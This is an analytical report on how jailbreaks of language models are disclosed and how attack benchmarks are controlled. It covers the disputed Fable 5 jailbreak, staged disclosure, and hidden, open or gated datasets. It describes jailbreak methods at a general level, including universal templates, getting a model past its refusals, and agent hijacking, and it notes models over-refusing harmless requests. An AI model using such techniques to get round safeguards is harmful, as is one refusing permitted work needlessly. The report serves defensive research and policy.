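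The US government may have learned from what happened in June, or may trust OpenAI more than Anthropic, so the difference doesn't prove that the British approach works better. But developers have a much stronger reason to cooperate with an institute that reports a flaw and helps them repair it than with officials who might respond by removing the product. The disadvantage is that the institute depends on that cooperation, because it can show a developer that its safeguards fail but can't make the developer fix them.

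A government could use both approaches by sending every report to its testers first and restricting a model only if they confirm a serious danger and the developer fails to act. The United States already has suitable testers in CAISI, which is part of Lutnick's department. Neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan describe CAISI checking Amazon's report before Lutnick sent his letter.

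## Publishing jailbreaks openly

A private report does little good if the developer ignores it, and most independent researchers cannot force a reply. Publishing a jailbreak doesn't require anyone's cooperation, but it gives attackers the jailbreak too.

### Who publishes jailbreaks

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues released a method for generating jailbreaks automatically, after telling the companies that hosted the commercial models they had attacked. They defended full release by arguing that the method was simple, resembled earlier work and would have occurred to any determined team. Willison (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, reported that one of the published strings worked when he pasted it into ChatGPT, so OpenAI had evidently not blocked it by the time it became public.

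Developers also publish jailbreaks of their own models. In April 2024 Anthropic described one that relied on very long prompts, after briefing academics and rival companies in confidence. It wanted other researchers' help with a problem that was hard to fix, and it expected somebody else to discover such a simple technique soon. It also argued that the models of the time did not yet pose catastrophic risks. That argument is much weaker now that Anthropic and OpenAI pay tens of thousands of dollars for biology jailbreaks, so the 2024 release is a poor precedent for publishing a similar finding today.

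Security firms have commercial reasons to publish. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines* announced that 11 jailbreaks from the company's existing collection worked on Claude Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The post also promoted 0DIN's scanner, which runs known attacks against a customer's models. Buyers can learn from these counts, without seeing any prompts, that Anthropic's safeguards have improved.

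The best-known individual publisher is Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker who posts on X. Pliny posted a jailbreak for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models almost immediately after their release in August 2025. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbroken on day 1* (2025) notes that he went public even though OpenAI was running a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks in those models. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, he said he thoroughly enjoyed finding new kinds of attack. A private bounty with an NDA probably has limited appeal to people who jailbreak models for fun or recognition, because it offers money but doesn't let them share their work publicly.

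Other finders publish because private reporting has failed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list retaliation and forcing a quick fix among the motives for publishing, and compare this to a recent case where an independent researcher publicly disclosed six Microsoft vulnerabilities.

### Pliny's disputed jailbreak of Fable 5

Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Pliny claimed on X to have "liberated" it. He posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He also posted what he said was the system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives the model. Anthropic had not confirmed the prompt was genuine, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

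Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a spokesperson said that Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly every language model, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. The company said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers and that the rest contained only general, already public information. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage more widely and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous material.

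The two sides were partly using different definitions of a jailbreak. A model's training is one of its safeguards, so talking it out of a refusal is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if the answer is harmless. Anthropic counted only techniques that defeat its core protections and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

They also disagreed about facts that outsiders could not check. Fable 5 hands risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, which may explain the answers that Anthropic said came from elsewhere. A screenshot doesn't reliably show which model wrote the text. Anthropic could check its own records, but it had an interest in the result. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) nevertheless treated the model's cyber restrictions as broken.

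0DIN blamed Pliny's post for the government order that took Fable 5 offline on 12 June. The other evidence, including the statements by Anthropic and Katie Moussouris that Willison quotes, suggests that Amazon's report led to the order. Pliny's post may have added to officials' unease, but nobody has shown that it did.

### Arguments for publishing

One argument for open publication is that users and buyers deserve to know how well a model's safeguards work. Developers' own statements are not neutral, and general safety ratings can hide large differences between models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment in its summer 2026 index. Yet in FAR.AI's tests that summer, Google's flagship model was far easier to jailbreak than the other two companies' models. The grade covers how well companies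 test their models, not how well the models resist attack, so it is little help to a buyer comparing resistance.

But buyers need the results of such tests, not the prompts. A hospital choosing between two models can use a count from a tester it trusts, but would find it hard to judge a working jailbreak. The dispute over Fable 5 shows that a raw public claim can leave buyers more confused. This argument therefore supports publishing test results much more than publishing jailbreaks.

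Publication may also push a slow developer to act. ClawdBytes' *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* (2026) describes a researcher who went public in May after 94 days without a substantive answer. He had tried four Anthropic channels in the first week, and the only reply treated his finding as a product suggestion. On day 58 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which he said still had the flaw. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude models show jailbreak vulnerabilities, exfiltrate data* reports that another researcher published a jailbreak of the Claude 4.6 models without redactions after 27 days of silence. Both accounts come from the researchers' side. If they are accurate, the first researcher waited longer than both CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure period and the software industry's usual 90 days, and the second published before either period had passed.

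This kind of pressure exposes the public most, although they didn't cause the delay. If the jailbreak also works on other companies' models, publication exposes the users of those models too, including models from companies that never received a report.

Publicity also does not always lead to a lasting fix. In April 2025 CERT/CC publicly described a type of jailbreak called "Inception" that affected several companies' models. In December 2026 iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), retelling an article in IEEE Spectrum, reported on a researcher who had worked with CERT staff and had reported a jailbreak of the same name to Anthropic. Anthropic marked it "resolved", but he said the same prompts still worked on Claude when he retried them. The name and the CERT connection suggest that this was the technique in the 2025 notice. If so, more than a year and a half of publicity about the type had not led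 to a lasting fix. Publishing the full prompts might have put more pressure on Anthropic, but it would also have given attackers a working jailbreak.

Publishing a jailbreak also lets others check the researchers' results. A claimed success rate depends on who or what graded the answers, and automated graders make mistakes. Other scientists may also want to run the same attack against a new defence.

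A vetted laboratory can do both with a restricted copy. Publication doesn't guarantee that outsiders can repeat a test of a hosted model, because the developer may have changed the model or its classifiers since. Results are easiest to repeat on an open-weight model because downloaded copies don't change, but for the same reason a published jailbreak does the most lasting damage there.

Some evidence supports the argument that attackers already know about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak in September 2025, and Pliny independently developed one that used similar techniques and worked on GPT-5.2. Some attackers may not need a jailbreak, because one company openly sells access to AI without the usual restrictions (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*). Many older prompts have also been public for years, although developers have blocked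 some of them.

However, two skilled people finding the same technique does not mean that every attacker knows it. Most attackers are less capable than Pliny, and an unrestricted model is probably less capable than the best models with safeguards. Publication can also make it easier to find new jailbreaks. CNAS (2026) credits a method published that February with starting a new era of easier discovery, and cites the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5, found in six hours soon afterwards. But the institute's staff helped to develop the method and would have had it without publication, which weakens the example.

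If attackers already know a jailbreak, that removes an objection to publishing it, but a finder who wants to help defenders still has to explain why telling the developers privately would not be enough.

### Arguments for withholding

One argument for withholding jailbreak prompts is that people can easily reuse them. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak is a template into which anybody can insert a harmful question, and he did not have to adapt it to each model. Someone who could never have invented it could use it within a minute. Software attack code, by contrast, often needs some adjustment to the target.

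A published prompt is easy to copy, which makes it easy for a developer to recognise. There is therefore less reason to keep a prompt secret once it has spread widely, but being recognisable gives no protection in the first days after publication. The Inception case suggests that some developers may not reliably block even a known prompt.

Fixes are also partial, so someone who has read a full description of a technique can keep trying variations until one works. On this view, someone who finds a jailbreak should keep the method secret even after the developer announces a fix.

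If publication had to wait for a complete repair, almost nothing would be published, since developers rarely repair a jailbreak completely. The public could not learn from old failures, and a developer could postpone publication by leaving its repair unfinished. A long but fixed delay avoids both problems. 0DIN (2026) lists a jailbreak of three Claude models as disclosed on 19 August 2025 and published on 11 August 2026, almost a year later. 0DIN rated it low severity. A delay of that length is probably longer than most harmless findings need, and may be too short for a dangerous one.

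The strongest reason to keep a jailbreak secret permanently is that nobody can repair old copies of open-weight models. In Barton-Cooper's tests, several of these models were almost completely vulnerable to his jailbreak.

Anyone with some technical skill can alter an open-weight model so that it stops refusing, and people already share altered copies online. An attacker who has such a copy gains nothing from a jailbreak for that model. Someone who finds a jailbreak should therefore worry more about hosted models on which the same prompt works than about the open-weight model itself. Withholding the jailbreak matters more if the best open-weight models have protections that are hard to remove, or if the people most likely to misuse these models only know how to paste in a prompt.

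### Releasing a jailbreak in stages

Most of these arguments apply to only part of a jailbreak. Buyers need the results, developers need the prompt, and almost nobody needs the harmful outputs. Someone who finds a jailbreak can therefore release the parts at different times and to different people.

In *From safety research prompt to cross-model universal*, Barton-Cooper (2026) gives an unusually full account of disclosing a jailbreak. He began warning developers in September 2025, through official channels where he could find them and informal ones elsewhere. The account he later published includes results for 23 models from seven providers and names the general techniques, all of which other researchers had already described. He withheld the prompt and the way he had combined the techniques. He will not release the prompt publicly, but affected developers and AI safety institutes can request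 an unredacted report by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

A researcher can publish detailed results about a jailbreak while keeping the method secret. Barton-Cooper, for example, removed the parts of his prompt one at a time to see which mattered most. He published the effect of each removal on each model but called the parts "component-1" to "component-6", so only those with the full report know what they are. Removing component-1 almost completely protected some models, while removing component-6 made no difference.

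He was unsure whether even this was too much. Naming the most vulnerable models puts pressure on their developers, but it also shows attackers which models to target. The list of techniques could help someone build a similar prompt, since only the combination is new. His reasons for publishing were that the techniques were already known, the results were valuable to defenders and the public, and FAR.AI had already published at a similar level of detail. He added that an independent researcher should not have to settle such questions alone.

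After the private warnings, some developers fixed the vulnerability, while others kept releasing new models without fixing it. Grok was among the easiest models to jailbreak in the autumn of 2025 but resisted the same prompt much better in later tests. SpaceXAI did not answer his report and has not confirmed that it acted on it. A developer that doesn't answer may still be fixing the problem, so a finder who hears nothing should retest the model, where the rules allow it, before concluding that only publication will work.

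Barton-Cooper had also come close to publishing the jailbreak by accident. He had built a tool that generated examples of AI systems misbehaving, for safety research, and planned to release its code. He turned a prompt from that code into the jailbreak in only a few hours. He now advises researchers to ask, before sharing a tool, how easily someone could convert it to harmful use.

*Unvalidated Trust* takes a similar approach. Its author, Dominik Schwarz, shares the full transcripts only with affected companies and peer reviewers, and recipients of the full archive have no permission to pass it on. The public version replaces details such as file locations and system commands with neutral placeholders but keeps the order of the steps, so that readers can see how each failure developed. This is a compromise, because a skilled reader might work out some of the missing details.

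Owiredu-Ashley (2026) did not warn Anthropic, Google or OpenAI before publishing *ADVERSA*, which reports that his automated attacker succeeded in four of 15 conversations with their models. He withheld the successful prompts and two of the harmful goals. He argued that the companies did not need notice because the general techniques were widely known and he had found no new technical flaw.

This reasoning is weak. A company may know about a type of trick without knowing that a particular version still works on its latest model, and one working example can be enough to train a better classifier. Sending the four transcripts would have taken little effort and put nobody at risk.

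Owiredu-Ashley's caution about the prompts is also hard to reconcile with the release of the attacker model that wrote them, which his paper announces. Three of the model's four successes came on the first attempt, so someone with the computing power to run it could probably generate similar prompts. The expensive hardware needed to run a model of that size gives some protection, but withholding prompts achieves little when the finder also releases the model that wrote them.

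| | Barton-Cooper | *Unvalidated Trust* | Owiredu-Ashley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers warned | Those he could reach | Affected companies | None |
| Working prompts in public | No | Sanitised versions only | No |
| Who may see the full material | Affected developers and AI safety institutes | Affected companies and peer reviewers | Researchers who ask him, for replication |
| Main public material | Results for 23 models and the general techniques | Scoring rules, summary figures and redacted examples | Code, conversation logs and the attacker model |

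### Proving possession without publishing

In July 2026 Pliny reportedly broke with his usual practice by withholding a jailbreak said to work on every model tested. If he gave the method to the developers, this was close to the first stage of coordinated disclosure. If he didn't, they learned that they had a problem but had no example to help them fix it. Either way, the public had to take the claim on trust, only a month after the dispute over Fable 5.

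A cryptographic commitment can remove part of the doubt. The finder adds a long random string *r* to her prompt *m* and computes the hash of the two together, *c* = H(*r*, *m*). She publishes *c* and keeps *r* and *m* secret. Months later she reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches *c*.

She cannot substitute a better prompt in the meantime, because finding another text with the same code is practically impossible. Readers also cannot work backwards from the code to the prompt. The random string *r* protects her against guessing. Without it, a computer could hash a candidate prompt for each of the about 100 million combinations of FAR.AI's public techniques in minutes and look for a match. If *r* is 256 bits long, a guesser would also have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ random strings for each candidate, which no computer can do.

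In the theatre example, a visitor could post a code on opening night and reveal his odd wording at the end of the season. The theatre would then know that he had the wording on opening night, but not that it had worked, since the chatbot may have changed. He could also have posted codes for a thousand untested wordings and revealed only the one that later worked. A commitment is therefore most useful when it also covers a dated transcript, which the developer can compare with its own records. The commitment does not help the developer until the finder reveals the method.

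Schwarz offers reviewers and affected companies a commitment with a narrower purpose, a code they can use to confirm that they all have the same unaltered data from his restricted archive. He doesn't publish the code, so it offers no proof to the wider public.

### What researchers say about disclosure

Academic conferences could make disclosure decisions more consistent. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) proposes that authors who find vulnerabilities should usually warn the affected vendors, or a coordinator, early enough for the flaws to be fixed before publication. Submissions would describe the steps taken and the timetable. Authors who decided not to give a warning would have to explain why and say how else they were reducing the harm.

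There seems to be no survey of disclosure in jailbreak papers, so it is unclear how often their authors warn developers, how long they wait before publishing or how much they redact. For computer security more broadly, *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) examined 1,154 papers and found that 257 (22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. Many security papers don't report a vulnerability in anyone's product, so those that don't mention disclosure may have had nothing to disclose. The survey also found that papers rarely give the deeper reasoning behind their authors' ethical decisions.

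The same survey offers some evidence that formal requirements help. Universities commonly require an ethics review for studies with human participants, and of 116 papers on such studies, 102 discussed ethics and 99 mentioned a review board. Researchers in that field may be more interested in ethics, but a routine question from reviewers probably makes the subject harder to skip.

A rule that only requires an explanation would not have changed much in Owiredu-Ashley's case, since he explained why he warned nobody. Reviewers would have to judge whether the explanation was good enough. They could reasonably reject "the technique is already known" unless the author had checked that the developers knew it still worked on their current models. Conferences also have no influence over people who publish on X, where a jailbreak can reach attackers long before any reviewer would have seen it.

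## Who controls shared attack datasets and benchmarks

Researchers collect jailbreaks into benchmarks, standard tests that compare how well different models resist attack. Developers want these attacks so they can fix their models, but once they have trained a model on them, the benchmark no longer shows how well it resists unfamiliar attacks. Whoever controls the collection has to choose between helping developers fix their models and keeping the benchmark useful as a test, and also has to keep working attacks away from people who would misuse them.

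### What each part of a benchmark reveals

A jailbreak benchmark contains harmful requests, attack prompts that disguise those requests, a grader that decides whether each answer is harmful, and a score. The grader is usually another language model.

The harmful requests in a benchmark are often the safest part to publish. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) released 100 of them in *JailbreakBench*, including one for a phishing email, and most people could think of similar ones. Specialist requests are riskier, because a list of them could teach a novice what to ask for. One such list is the set of 180 technical requests for FAR.AI's leaderboard. Timm and colleagues asked two experts to review each request, and revised any that had an innocent use.

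The attack prompts are more dangerous, because anyone can copy and use them for as long as they work. A developer with a copy of the grader can tune a model until its answers pass, whether or not they are safe. The marking guide can be dangerous too. Timm and colleagues wrote theirs by collecting ten answers to each request from a jailbroken model and extracting the key information, so each guide partly outlines the harmful answer.

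Even a benchmark score can help an attacker choose which model to target. MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, publishes each model's overall result but not its result for each type of harm. For weapons capable of mass casualties, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than an average across all models.

### How training on a benchmark distorts its score

The usual score is the attack success rate:

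attack success rate = harmful answers under attack ÷ all graded answers under attack

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, also send each model the same requests without disguise. They subtract the share of safe answers under attack from the share without an attack, and call the result the resilience gap. A model that answers safely 95% of the time without an attack and 80% under attack has a gap of 15 percentage points.

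In a made-up example, a benchmark has 100 public attack prompts and 100 hidden ones, and 40 in each set work on model A. Model A's developer then trains it on the public set. Model B's developer ignores the benchmark and builds general defences.

| | Public attacks that succeed | Hidden attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Model A before training | 40% | 40% |
| Model A after training on the public attacks | 2% | 34% |
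| Model B | 12% | 13% |

Model A now looks six times as safe as model B on the public attacks, but it fails more than twice as often as model B on the hidden ones. The training made model A slightly safer, but most of the improvement in its public score came from learning the public attacks, which is called overfitting.

Training on shared attacks can teach a model to block new variants of them. Peng and colleagues' classifier, trained on imitations of a few working jailbreaks, also blocked altered versions that weren't in its training data. Outsiders can use a hidden set of attacks to check whether a model has learned to do this or has only memorised the shared examples.

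A model can also score well by refusing too much. Chao and colleagues therefore pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. Meta's Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, so its resistance to some attacks may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer. In the MLCommons tests, three of eight models gave fewer harmful answers when an attack disguised the request than when the request was plain. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to understand the disguised requests or recognised the disguises and refused, or that the grader may have misread the answers. Testing harmless requests in the same disguises would help show whether a model refuses because of the harm or only because of the unusual format.

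### An open repository

JailbreakBench makes everything public, including attack prompts, the models' answers and the grader. Chao and colleagues built it because researchers often couldn't repeat jailbreak studies whose authors had withheld their prompts. Anyone can submit new attacks. The organisers, who come mainly from universities, forbid submitters to use the official grader while developing an attack, and may check entries by hand. Research grants and fellowships, including some from Google and Amazon, supported the team.

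Leading AI companies saw the prompts and results before publication, but the project's rules don't give them the power to block an entry. Chao and colleagues argued that most attack code was already public, that search engines could supply most of the harmful information, and that developers could train on the prompts. These arguments are reasonable for attacks paired with a request for a phishing email, but they would be much weaker for FAR.AI's expert-reviewed weapons requests, which the team designed to be specific and valuable to an attacker.

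Within two months of JailbreakBench's open release, other researchers had used parts of it, including the Google team behind Gemini 1.5. But public attacks go out of date. One popular handwritten prompt succeeded 90% of the time on Vicuna, an open-weight model, and never on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably blocked it because it was so well known. In October 2026 Maple and colleagues still treated JailbreakBench as a leading example of open release, although the models in its original tests are now very old.

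### A hidden attack set

MLCommons does not disclose the attacks in its jailbreak benchmark. In the first version, released in 2025, it also hid the names of the 39 text models it tested. Version 1.0, released in October 2026, names the models. It combines 264 harmful requests with 12 techniques from published research, practitioners and outside contributors. MLCommons publishes its classification of techniques, its marking rules and the grader's error rates, but withholds the specific techniques, the finished prompts, the code and the models that make up the grader.

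Approved auditors and researchers can examine the withheld material under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues mention only one such review, in which a member organisation checked the attack code. The requests come from a public practice set, so for now the secrecy depends on the disguises. MLCommons plans to take future requests from a private set.

Hidden attacks are hard to use on commercial models because an outsider has to send the prompts to computers that the developer controls, and the developer could keep them. This is one reason MLCommons tested only open-weight models. Another is that the terms of some commercial services may forbid such testing. The benchmark therefore has no results for Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's commercial models, although MLCommons plans to include closed systems later.

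Across the eight models, the share of answers graded harmful rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. Outsiders can't easily judge how accurate these figures are. On a sample of answers that people also graded, the grader missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the reported rate of harmful answers would then have been at least 37.9%, even for perfectly safe models. The sample was probably harder to grade than the typical answer. Someone with access to the grader could measure its errors on the actual results.

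Some of the detailed figures also rest on very few answers. Without an attack, the models gave harmful answers to 1.56% of requests about violent crime, which is three of the 192 answers that eight models gave to 24 requests each. For a single model, one answer changes the rate by about four percentage points. MLCommons is withholding these detailed results until it can publish margins of error with them. It wants to eventually release the results for child sexual exploitation, because child-safety experts said the results would help organisations that respond to it.

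With a hidden benchmark, outsiders also depend on the organisers to report their own mistakes. Maple and colleagues disclosed that one of the eight models had helped to generate one of the attacks used to test it. This may have made the model look less resistant, but they calculated that it did not change the model's grade. Outsiders could not have discovered the overlap from the published results. MLCommons could publish a cryptographic commitment to the attack set before testing, like the one a finder can use for a single jailbreak. This would at least show that it hadn't swapped attacks after seeing the scores.

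### Replacing old prompts

A hidden set still becomes less useful over time, because developers learn to block the underlying techniques and prompts sometimes leak. MLCommons (2026) has been building a system to replace prompts in AILuminate, its broader safety benchmark. It plans to retire prompts that no longer measurably separate safer models from less safe ones, replace them from a reserve, and check that the new set still covers every type of harm.

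The new prompts will come from MLCommons staff, volunteers at member organisations, hired specialists and members of the public who pass a qualification process. MLCommons plans to record who wrote each prompt and why it was included. This will matter if a volunteer works for a company whose model the benchmark tests, since the volunteer would know some of the prompts in advance.

MLCommons reports that its AILuminate benchmark scored 75 out of 100 for longevity in BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmarks, while the median for 26 benchmarks was 5. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but at least four people co-wrote both the BenchRisk paper and the paper on the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. The low median still suggests that few benchmarks come with any plan for keeping them useful.

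Practice tests can weaken a hidden set too. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes an online practice test for AILuminate that uses the private grader and a random half of the full prompt set. If MLCommons drew a new half each time, four practice tests would put about 94% of the prompts through a company's system. The company could then train on them unless its agreement with MLCommons prevented this. A separate set of practice prompts, such as the one in AILuminate's offline test, avoids the problem but predicts the official result less precisely.

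### Attacks that the tested companies can see

FAR.AI sends the unredacted report to the companies it tests, so they can train on the attacks that determined their place on the leaderboard. This suits the leaderboard's purpose, because it accompanies a minimum standard for safeguards and FAR.AI wants every developer to block the known attacks in it. A good result shows that a company has done this basic work.

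FAR.AI can also renew the test easily by drawing another 1,000 random combinations of its techniques. A company that had only memorised the old prompts would probably do badly on the new ones, but one that had learned to block the techniques in any combination would still earn a good score. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI also held back some attacks, which could later help check whether defences work beyond the published standard.

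FAR.AI decides which attacks and models the leaderboard includes, and promises to update it as new models appear. Companies could correct factual errors before the first edition came out in July 2026. The leaderboard covers only weapons and cyberattacks. Maple and colleagues point out that it leaves out harms such as self-harm and hate, which matter to an organisation buying a general-purpose chatbot.

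Gray Swan, a security company, collects new attacks by running public contests. Gray Swan (2025) describes a month-long contest with the UK AI Security Institute in which participants attacked 22 models and shared $171,800 in prizes. The company concealed the models' names until the end. The organisers planned to publish test cases but keep a leaderboard private, to discourage overfitting and misuse. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that CAISI, the UK institute and several leading labs worked with Gray Swan on a later study of contest data.

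Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a redesigned contest platform on 20 October 2026, with a $300,000 challenge and a prize pool from Gray Swan and leading AI labs. The labs are therefore helping to pay people to attack models like their own, as they do with bug bounties. This gives them useful attack data, but it could compromise a public ranking if a sponsor saw the test before its competitors did. Rules like those at ARC Prize, which runs a different type of AI benchmark, would help. No sponsor there can see unpublished test data, however much it contributes, and staff with an interest in a lab take no part in decisions about testing it.

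The Frontier Model Forum's datasets are the most closely held. Its members developed them under their confidential agreement to deal with biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have harmless or harmful purposes. For example, a question about how a virus spreads could come from a nurse or from someone planning an attack. In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum said it hoped to say more about these resources later in the year. It also planned to give others who work on AI safety some tools that are too sensitive to publish, but did not explain who would qualify.

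The Forum's members both write the test and take it. That is acceptable when they use it to improve their own safeguards, because a company that memorised the answers would mostly be fooling itself. But the results would be a poor basis for assuring governments or customers that the models are safe.

| | Who can see the attack data | Who decides what goes in | Who pays | How the data change | What tested companies can do |
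|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Anyone | The academic organisers | Research grants and fellowships | Anyone can submit attacks | Use the data like anyone else |
| MLCommons | Approved auditors and researchers | MLCommons, after consulting members and outside experts | An industry association with sponsors | New versions add attacks | Get 14 days' notice, and decline publication if their licence forbids benchmarking |
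| Gray Swan | Gray Swan and its research partners | Gray Swan and its partners | Gray Swan and AI labs | Each contest produces new attacks | Join as partners or sponsors |
| FAR.AI | Tested companies and approved applicants | FAR.AI | FAR.AI, a nonprofit | FAR.AI revises the standard and can draw new combinations | Correct errors before publication |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | The Forum, an industry body | Not public | Help to write the test |

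Sponsors and members can influence a benchmark without seeing its attacks. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that sponsors could choose to appear in the first public AILuminate results, while less prominent companies had no such guarantee. For the jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons chose models by their monthly downloads, with at most one per company in each of two size classes. A published selection rule gives sponsors less influence over the ranking. MLCommons' members still help shape what it publishes, and one of them proposed the rule about margins of error. The rule is sensible, but it also delays the release of results that could embarrass a member.

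### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Most benchmarks send each model prompts prepared in advance, but a real attacker reads the reply and tries something else. Adapting to the replies can greatly raise the success rate, as Chao and colleagues' results for GPT-4 show. A popular handwritten prompt never worked, and prompts that researchers had developed on another model worked 4% of the time. Two methods that adjusted their prompts to GPT-4's responses succeeded 34% and 78% of the time.

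Adaptive attacks don't always succeed. On Llama-2, one adaptive method failed completely, another succeeded only 3% of the time, and a third reached 90%. A benchmark with only the first two would have made Llama-2 look almost impossible to jailbreak. Chao and colleagues warn that testing a new defence with old prompts shows only the minimum that attackers can achieve.

The problem remains with recent models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's fixed attacks but not those by the UK AI Security Institute's testers, though the testers were highly skilled and used different requests.

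The success rate for single attempts also understates what a persistent attacker can do. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded (about 3.4%). In a later contest that Gray Swan describes, where attackers had to hijack an AI agent without the user noticing, 8,648 of 272,000 attempts succeeded (about 3.2%). If every attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, somebody who made 100 attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰).

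Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and some models are much harder to break than others. But the calculation helps explain how attackers can break every agent even when most of their attempts fail. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that Gray Swan's contestants eventually broke every agent they attacked, although they succeeded in only about one chat in 25. Zou works for Gray Swan, which benefits when companies distrust fixed benchmarks. The contests tested agents that use tools, so the figures may not apply to ordinary chatbots.

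Contest data lose some of their value once they become a benchmark. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), participants knew which defences protected a simulated email assistant and adapted their attacks accordingly. The organisers then released the prompts to help test future defences, but nobody has adapted those prompts to the new defences.

Measuring how long experts take to break a model avoids some of these problems. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, the time the UK AI Security Institute needed rose from 10 minutes to seven hours for some models within six months. A success rate could not have shown this improvement, because the testers succeeded every time. However, these tests are expensive, and the results depend on who does the testing. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, suggests a cheaper check, in which developers would report results under two testing conditions and manually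 review any model whose success rates differ between the two by more than 15 percentage points.

Fixed attacks are still good at finding weak safeguards. On Grok and Gemini, FAR.AI's random combinations and its expert's choices produced almost the same ranking of the ten weak spots (five areas per model), with a correlation of 0.93. So a fixed test that takes little effort can show a developer where to start, but adaptive testing becomes essential once a model passes.

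### Choosing between open, gated and hidden designs

Open data are best for checking research, at least on open-weight models. A student can download JailbreakBench and rerun an old attack to check a published result. With hidden data, outsiders must rely on published methods and auditors. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators to share enough for people to understand and trust their results. MLCommons meets much of this standard without releasing any prompts, but an audit by a non-member would make its results more convincing.

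Keeping attack data hidden best protects them from misuse by strangers, but it delays repairs. Maple and colleagues think developers should learn in general terms how a model failed, but not receive the test prompts, which would help them most with a repair. Withholding the prompts does only modest harm while MLCommons uses known techniques, which developers can find elsewhere. It would do much more harm if a contributor submitted a new universal jailbreak that worked on several commercial models. The organisers should send such a jailbreak to the affected developers immediately, even though this spoils it as a test question.

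Restricted access can also favour large companies. FAR.AI accepts requests from frontier developers and "established security researchers", so a student with no track record might not qualify. The Forum's members can prepare with data that a startup has never seen. If governments or customers demanded good scores on restricted benchmarks, small labs would be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to safety.

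Organisers could reduce this disadvantage by running outsiders' models and defences against the hidden attacks and returning only the scores. MLCommons plans to offer benchmarking as a service, which could work this way if small labs can afford it. The organisers would have to limit attempts, because a lab that submitted hundreds of slightly different versions and kept the best-scoring one would gradually overfit to the hidden set without seeing it.

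An organiser can also divide a benchmark's attacks by purpose. With 300 attacks, the organiser could publish 100 that developers have already blocked for academics to study freely, give 100 to the affected developers for repairs and training, and keep 100 for scoring. After each round, the organiser would give the scored attacks to developers and replace them with new ones. The disadvantage is that the scoring attacks might keep working until the round ends. A six-month wait does little harm for a jailbreak that produces insults, but jailbreaks that give real help with weapons should never be in the scoring set unless the affected developers already have them.
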